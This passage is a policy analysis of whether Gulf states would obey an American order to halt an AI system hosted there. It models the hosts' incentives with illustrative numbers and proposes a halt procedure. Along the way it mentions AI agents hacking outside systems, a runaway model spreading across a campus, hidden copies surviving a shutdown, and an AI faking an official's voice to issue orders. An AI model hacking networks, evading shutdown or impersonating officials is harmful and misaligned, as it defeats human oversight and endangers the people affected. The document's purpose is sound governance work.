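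| Project Freedom, May 2026 | Saudi bases and airspace | Delayed interceptors | Saudi Arabia refused, then restored access | About 3 days | Possible US troop cuts |
| New strikes on Iran, May 2026 | Use of territory and airspace | None reported | Both refused, and Trump postponed the attack | Days | None reported |
| Trade with Iran, August 2026 | An end to trade and finance | Sanctions on Dubai companies | UAE announced a complete halt | Weeks | Did not refuse |

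Both states resisted most firmly when a demand threatened their oil income or exposed them to attack. Saudi officials feared that supporting Project Freedom would make the kingdom a target, and Iran's strikes on the UAE that week suggest they had reason to. The Huawei dispute fits this pattern less well, because the UAE could have replaced its mobile networks without endangering its rulers or its budget. Hindsight also makes it easy to assume that whatever a government refused to give up was vital to it.

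A specific reward helped only when the state could not get something similar elsewhere. Washington twice offered the UAE advanced American technology in return for removing Chinese equipment. The UAE gave up the F-35 purchase because France could supply fighters without the same conditions. No other country could supply chips as good as Nvidia's, and G42 complied. Complying was also easier for G42, which had to replace equipment only in its own data centres, whereas removing Huawei would have meant rebuilding much of the country's mobile network.

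Even the prospect of a reward as large as a defence treaty has not persuaded Saudi Arabia to establish relations with Israel. Trump has claimed that he also made this a condition of a civilian nuclear deal. According to Hindustan Times, Saudi Arabia still insists on a clear path to a Palestinian state. Trump sent the nuclear deal to Congress in August anyway, which gave the Saudis another reason to doubt that American conditions are final.

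The most consistent difference between the cases is whether the state already wanted the outcome. The UAE wanted to punish Iran for attacking its ships, and G42 wanted to become a major customer and partner of American AI companies. In the cases of outright refusal, the state had no such wish. The compliance record therefore looks better for Washington than it is.

Khalifa port and Project Freedom are therefore the most informative cases, because in each a reluctant state changed course under pressure. Abu Dhabi reportedly paused construction at the port for about a year, while the change over Project Freedom came too late for the original mission. Still, a halt order might need only a temporary stop. A year's pause would give American officials time to examine a dangerous AI system.

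### How far the pattern carries over

Most of these demands gave the host months to bargain, find alternatives and wait for Washington to turn to other matters. G42 had time to buy new equipment before it gave up the old. The OPEC+ cut and Project Freedom are the clearest cases in which Washington needed an answer within days, and Saudi Arabia initially refused both times. These refusals count against assuming that urgency makes a dependent state comply, although two cases can't establish a rule, especially when both touched vital Saudi interests.

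Project Freedom also resembles a halt order in that Trump announced it before settling its terms with Saudi Arabia, whose bases he needed. i24NEWS reported that Saudi Arabia would keep restricting its airspace until the United States gave it proper protection against Iranian attacks and told it more about US military plans. A halt order based on secret evidence would probably prompt a similar request for information, and American officials might have only hours to answer it.

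The escort mission also differs from an AI halt in two ways that favour Washington. Helping the mission could have led Iran to fire missiles at Saudi cities, while switching off an AI system would not. Saudi Arabia could also block the mission by withholding permission, but withholding permission would be enough to block a halt only if a Gulf company were running the system.

None of the cases involved closing a prized national project within days. Khalifa port is the closest in form, because the UAE halted work at a particular site in response to American intelligence that it publicly disputed. But the builder was Chinese and Abu Dhabi lost little prestige when the work stopped, so the case is more like halting a foreign customer's model in a G42 data centre than halting G42's own. G42's break with China did involve a national champion, but the company came out of it with a new American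 investor and a better chance of buying chips.

A stopped AI system would also be easier to restart in secret than a construction project. Satellites can show a building going up, but an operator that had saved a training run could resume it inside a closed hall, on machines that appeared to be doing ordinary work. If the UAE did let work at Khalifa resume, Washington would have good reason to want inspectors inside a data centre after a halt, not just a promise from the government.

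Neither state has a record of being generally more obedient than the other. The demands Washington made of the UAE alone mostly concerned Chinese technology and Iran, while those it made of Saudi Arabia alone concerned oil and airspace. When Washington wanted the same thing from both, as it did over oil and over strikes on Iran in May, they usually gave the same answer. Saudi Arabia has not yet faced a public test over AI as costly as G42's, because Humain promised to avoid Huawei before it had built much.

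A refusal might also be hard to recognise. New Lines Magazine observes that allies have learned to say no to Trump in private and on procedural grounds. The UAE cited technical requirements when it left the F-35 talks, and its energy minister called the OPEC+ cut a technical decision. A Gulf government might say that its engineers needed another day to shut an AI system down safely, whether it intended to comply or to keep the system running.

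## How an AI crisis would change the calculation

When Washington asked Saudi Arabia to delay an oil cut or open its airspace, the crown prince had a fair idea of the consequences of each answer. A halt order would concern an AI system whose value and danger nobody could measure in the few hours available. A host complies with such an order when D + (q − a) × L exceeds B. A crisis could change all five terms, and some of them could move in either direction.

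### How each term moves

The value of letting the system run (B) could rise sharply. If AI became so important that the Gulf states wanted more control over it, they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*.

A ruler might even think that with advanced AI he would no longer need a protector. B would then rise and L, the loss from American punishment, would fall. In the decision rule's first example, B was 20 and L was 100, and the host complied because the threat was worth 50, more than B. If B rises to 60 and L falls to 60, the same threat is worth only 30 and the host refuses.

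Acting on that belief this winter would be reckless. An AI model might help Emirati engineers design better air defences, but it could not replace the Patriot interceptors already fired. A ruler who thinks AI is powerful enough to replace an ally also has more reason to fear a system that nobody controls, so D, the harm he expects to avoid by halting, rises along with B. Whether B or D rises more probably depends on whether he thinks his own engineers are in control, and if the model belongs to G42, the company will tell him that they are.

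D can be broken down further:

D = chance that the system is dangerous × harm to the host if it is × share of that harm a halt would prevent

Suppose a host puts the chance of harm at 50 per cent, the size of the harm at 200 and the share a halt would prevent at 90 per cent. D is then 90, as in the decision rule's third example, where the host halted out of fear. If the host thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, D falls to 18. If it is convinced of the danger but copies of the system are already running elsewhere, so that a halt in Abu Dhabi would prevent only a tenth of the harm, D is 20. American officials could therefore convince a host that a system is dangerous and still not get it to halt.

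A crisis could make the threat of punishment more or less credible (q). A president who feared mass casualties would accept losses, including cancelled chip sales, that he would never accept over an ordinary dispute. But his officials would be busy with the emergency, and the host might expect them to forget about punishment once the emergency had passed.

The chance of suffering despite compliance (a) would rise if the order looked like a way to keep an American lead. The June order to Anthropic is an awkward precedent because it was aimed only at foreign nationals. However, it was withdrawn within weeks, which is some evidence that an emergency measure can be temporary.

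### Why it matters who gives the order

President Trump has said repeatedly that he will not slow AI down. In September, two days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle" AI (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*). He also said in that speech that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, which leaves him room to stop a particular system.

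His reluctance could make a halt order more persuasive. If a president who dislikes halting AI stops an American company's model, a host has good reason to think the danger is real. But a host would also know that this reluctance wouldn't stop him from halting a foreign competitor's model.

The table shows how much this could matter. The host begins by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. It then considers how often this official would issue the order if the system were dangerous, and how often if it were harmless. In the first row, the revised chance is

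0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 82%

The last column assumes harm of 200 and a halt that prevents 90 per cent of it. All the inputs are invented.

| Who orders what | Orders it if dangerous | Orders it if harmless | Revised chance of danger | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reluctant president stops an American model | 80% | 2% | 82% | 147 |
| The same president stops G42's model | 80% | 20% | 31% | 55 |
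| An official who favours halting AI in general stops either | 90% | 40% | 20% | 36 |

If B were 80 and the threat of punishment added only 10, as in the decision rule's second example, the host would comply in the first row and refuse in the other two.

A host would also want to know whether the official giving the order spoke for the president. In June the order came from the Commerce Secretary. Since October Trump has also had a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has told AI developers to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The AI Kill Switch Act would let another official, the Secretary of Homeland Security,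 order a shutdown.

If any of these officials ordered a halt, Sheikh Tahnoon or Mohammed bin Salman could telephone the White House. If the president sounded doubtful, the host government would have an excuse to wait. Public statements could also provide one. After outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN in November, Clayton said that officials had found no cyberattack, and Vance said "We don't see a crisis coming down," according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Both may well have been right. But if either man ordered a halt a few weeks later, a Gulf government could cite his earlier reassurance as a reason to wait.

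The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, gives a host little to rely on. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. None of these obliges a company to stop a system when the government asks. The executive order Trump signed the same day creates no duties for companies either, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

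The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, so the accord leaves out G42 and Humain, as well as Oracle and Amazon, which would operate important American sites in the Gulf. It could still produce useful evidence. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A host might believe an outside auditor's warning about an OpenAI model more readily than an American official's, particularly if OpenAI had shared the auditor's earlier reports with the host.

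### What a Democratic Congress could change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are planning many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). They could not order a halt on their own, because Trump can veto their bills until January 2029 and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts that investigations will come first. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

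Both parties are also divided over emergency shutdowns. In September the Senate blocked a bill by Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. The House has a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*). The bill is still in committee and has little chance of surviving a veto.

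If Trump ordered a halt, a Congress worried about AI would probably support punishing a host that refused, which raises q. But National Law Review names chip export controls among the measures most likely to pass, so a host that obeyed could still lose access to chips under a new law the following month, which raises a. If Congress demanded a halt that Trump opposed, the host could safely side with Trump, who controls the soldiers and export licences and can freeze assets.

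### Four scenarios

The four scenarios below are inferences from the decision rule and the two states' past behaviour, not findings. Neither government has faced an order of this kind. The numbers only illustrate how the terms might combine.

| Scenario | B | D | q | a | L | D + (q − a) × L | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American model is out of control and the host is afraid too | 10 | 147 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 177 | Complies |
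| The US halts its own companies, China continues, and Washington asks the Gulf company to stop as well | 60 | 33 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 43 | Refuses |
| The US orders only the Gulf company to stop | 80 | 55 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 | 65 | Refuses |
| The order comes during an Iranian attack | 20 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 200 | 40 | Complies |

A real government has more than two choices. If the two sides of the rule are nearly equal, it would probably delay or do only part of what Washington asked.

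### An American model out of control

If an OpenAI model in Abu Dhabi began breaking into outside networks and OpenAI itself wanted to stop it, the Emirati government would probably agree within hours. It has little to gain from a foreign company's runaway system, and its ministers could easily imagine an attack on their own ministries. OpenAI's agents have already hacked an Australian government portal and, in July, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

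Some delay is still likely. G42 might shut down one data hall and ask for evidence before shutting down its other customers' machines. The government might let OpenAI stop training but want to keep an older version of the model answering requests for its ministries. Such partial compliance could be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the older version has the same fault.

In Saudi Arabia, the response would depend on the site. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes between two of Humain's projects. Amazon is to run the cloud systems in one, so it could stop a model there itself. Humain is to own and operate the other, which uses Nvidia's chips, so Saudi staff would have to stop a model there if its developer could not.

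The host would be slower to comply if the developer disagreed with Washington. If OpenAI's engineers told Emirati officials privately that Washington was overreacting, the officials would have a reason to wait for a second opinion. Washington would also be asking for much more if the AI system had spread across the campus, because G42 would then have to shut down its own work as well. Bill Gates told NBC that AI systems cannot yet seize computers on their own and resist being shut down, so such a spread may not be an immediate worry.

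### A halt for American companies while China continues

An order to halt AI would require a president to reverse Trump's position, perhaps after a disaster. Suppose that president stops the largest training runs by American companies everywhere, including in the Gulf, while Chinese developers carry on. He also asks G42 and Humain not to take advantage of the pause.

Neither host could make OpenAI keep training, so the American runs would stop and leave the halls full of idle chips. The chips for one 35,000-chip hall are worth $2.3 billion. If they stay useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million. Abu Dhabi could afford that for months, especially if OpenAI kept paying rent, but G42's managers would see an opportunity to train their own model while their strongest competitors were not training.

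The host would have good reason to believe the warning, because Washington would be hurting its own companies. The host would have much less reason to think that halting the Gulf company would help. The table's D of 33 is based on an 82 per cent chance of danger and the assumption that this halt would prevent only a fifth of the harm.

Gulf governments would most likely respond with a public promise of restraint that had many exceptions. A government could forbid new training runs above some size, let existing ones finish and describe the remaining work as research. Saudi Arabia would find such a promise easier to keep than the UAE would, because Humain has fewer chips to leave idle. Both would watch what China did, because if it stopped too, a halt could prevent a larger share of the harm and neither ruler would fear falling behind. If China was clearly speeding up, even a sincere pause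 in the Gulf might last only weeks.

### An order to stop a Gulf company's own run

G42's own model is the hardest case for the view that dependence secures compliance. The order would stop a national project on the word of a government whose companies compete with it, and G42's engineers might see nothing wrong with the model. Abu Dhabi is still unlikely to refuse outright. It would more probably ask for the evidence and offer to let Americans inspect the system, while keeping it running. It might also cut the model off from the internet while training continued, or agree to pause for a day or two. A pause would help a great deal if the Americans used it to show the Emiratis what they had found.

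Washington might also learn about the run late. Chavez warns that a foreign data centre can grow in small steps, each apparently within the rules, until it is far larger than anything American officials reviewed. He adds that even officials who had approved a site in advance might still not know how the operator divides its computing or trains its models. An order has to name a system, and officials who didn't know which machines that system was using would need G42's help to write the order.

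The Emirati government might be more willing to comply if American companies had to stop similar runs at the same time, because the order would look much less like an attempt to hold G42 back. The date could also matter, because an order in February would arrive while G42 was seeking to renew its licence-free status, which expires in April, whereas an order in May might arrive just after it had secured a renewal. The Saudi government would probably pause sooner than Abu Dhabi, because its company, Humain, needs American permission for most of the chips it wants and would have less to lose by pausing.

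Washington might also be able to stop the run without the host's permission. Brookings notes that damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline. If the host believed that American forces or hackers would do this, it would gain little by refusing, and B would fall close to zero. But sabotage could kill people and would be an attack on a state that fought beside the United States this year. An Emirati ruler would probably believe the threat only if thousands of lives were plainly at stake.

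### An order during an Iranian attack

Missiles could be falling on Abu Dhabi when the United States asks for a halt to an American customer's model that G42 is running. This could happen soon. In November, regional officials said that American allies in the Middle East were stepping up efforts to prevent a return to all-out war with Iran, while Israel pressed Washington for a joint air campaign.

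The host would need American protection more than ever, so L doubles in the table. But hardly anyone would believe that American crews would stop defending the city, so the threat adds only 10. The host would probably comply anyway, because one customer's training run would seem unimportant that night and the site could use the spare electricity.

However, it might be hard to get the order to anyone. Sheikh Tahnoon would be dealing with the attack, and G42's technicians might be in shelters. The attack could also stop the system before the order did. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the region on March 1, and Brookings reports that the fires set off sprinklers, whose water did further damage. A site in that condition would be hard to inspect, and nobody could be sure that no copy of the model had survived on a working machine.

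The answer would change if the system was helping to defend the country, for example by tracking drones or directing repairs to the power grid. B might then be 60 instead of 20, and the host would refuse the order or keep that part running. American commanders might want the same exception. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard had hit Amazon's site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If the system had interfered with air defences, the host would stop it without being ordered to.

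Saudi Arabia would be more likely than the UAE to ask for something in return, such as an immediate delivery of interceptors.

### What the agreements contain now

The closest thing to an agreed procedure is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between Microsoft and G42. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, though the US and Emirati governments helped shape it. Its text is secret. Chavez reports that it commits G42 to follow American export law and security standards, sets up a joint committee that meets every quarter, and lets Microsoft seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. It appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres. The committee and the arbitration would be useless if a halt were needed within hours, and Chavez mentions no halt clause.

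Stargate UAE had no equivalent contract when Chavez wrote in October 2025. It came under a broader partnership between the US and the UAE, whose details were not fully public. Humain's projects had no published security agreement. Washington has since signed AI memoranda with both the UAE and Saudi Arabia and issued chip licences with undisclosed conditions. It is unclear whether any of these contains a halt procedure. A secret clause would do little to reassure a government that was not a party to it, and operators could not follow a procedure they had never heard of.

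### What researchers have proposed

Chavez recommends three levels of control. Governments would agree on the limits of each partnership, including its size and location. BIS would approve data centres in advance in exchange for audits, inspections and reports. Contracts between companies would apply these conditions to daily operations. He also wants AI specialists in important American embassies, who could monitor compliance as it happened and respond quickly to violations. Trusted countries would coordinate their projects through an international forum.

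A procedure for halting a system could be added at each level, though none of them includes one. The embassy specialists may be the most useful, because someone in Abu Dhabi would already know which engineer to call. Chavez himself warns that the host country's sovereignty over the buildings may override American influence, and that revoking a licence works only after the damage has been done.

Brookings has so far set out questions, in its August paper, about which kinds of AI work should go to which countries and under what conditions. It promises to assess technical, contractual and diplomatic safeguards over the following nine months. A procedure for halting AI would fit well in that programme.

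Other proposals would have the United States and the two Gulf states notify each other of large training runs in advance, sharing the planned dates, the amount of computing, the security measures and the model's expected abilities. An order to stop a run would then refer to one that both governments already knew about. Some commentators have suggested "data embassies", where American law would apply to data stored in a Gulf building. That would strengthen the legal claim, although Emirati or Saudi guards would still control access to the building.

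### A halt procedure agreed in advance

A workable clause would separate the pause from the argument about whether it was justified. It might run like this:

1. A named American official contacts a named official in the host government and a duty engineer at the site, using codes that show the order is genuine.
2. Within two hours, the engineer saves the system's state, stops it and disconnects its machines.
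3. Within 24 hours, the United States shows the host its evidence.
4. Within three days, inspectors from both countries confirm that the system has stopped and that no copy is running elsewhere on the site.
5. After seven days, the halt ends unless both governments agree to extend it.

The first step uses codes because a capable AI system, or an enemy, might imitate an American official's voice. The last step would be the hardest for Washington to accept because it gives the host a veto over any longer halt. But a host that knows the halt will end has less to lose by starting it.

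Choosing the named officials would be awkward. Clayton, the Commerce Secretary and the Homeland Security Secretary all have some claim to the American role, and the president would have to choose among them in advance. In the Gulf, Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, so in both countries the person with the power to approve a halt would also be responsible for the company that had to stop. The duty engineer therefore needs standing permission to pause the system without waiting for either man to answer.

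Joint exercises would show whether this worked. A drill at the site can measure how long a shutdown takes, but governments would also need to practise making the call at night, when the first official can't be reached, or during a missile alert. Some exercises should include a false order that the engineer ought to reject. Gulf officials would also see a system restart on time, which might reassure them more than a written promise.

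A promise to halt the same kinds of runs at home and abroad would address the suspicion that Washington only wanted to protect its lead. If a certain kind of model was too dangerous to run in Abu Dhabi, American companies would have to stop running it in Texas too. But a fault at one site, such as a break-in, would justify stopping only the machines there. Washington would find this promise hard to keep, because American officials have no quick and reliable legal way to shut down an unwilling company's data centre. The developers could make the promise more believable by accepting the same two-hour rule in their contracts for every site they use.

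These measures could change the outcome for G42's own model without a stronger threat. In the scenario above, the host refused because B was 80 and the other side of the rule came to 65. Suppose a seven-day limit and compensation for lost computing cut B to 50, and equal treatment lowered a from 0.3 to 0.15. The other side would rise to 80, and the host would comply. Compensation would be cheap, because a week's use of 35,000 chips is worth about $11 million at the rate given earlier.

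Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would have objections, including that their foreign customers might not like a shutdown mechanism in which the United States had a role. The two governments might accept the clause more easily if it were reciprocal, so that the UAE, for example, could order a week's pause of an American model running on its territory. American developers would dislike that, and Washington would have to decide whether a reliable halt in the Gulf was worth giving a foreign government the same power over OpenAI.

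The procedure would also fail if a ruler had decided that an AI system was worth more than the alliance. It would help mainly if the ruler was unsure, which is more likely, because it would make pausing the normal response and leave less time to bargain.

Washington has an early chance to ask for such a clause. If G42 applies to keep its licence-free status, the Commerce Department could make an agreed halt procedure a condition of renewal. It could add the same condition to Humain's next licence. If the administration isn't interested, Congress could try to use a chip export bill to require the clause, though Trump could veto the bill and the two Gulf governments would still have to agree to the clause.
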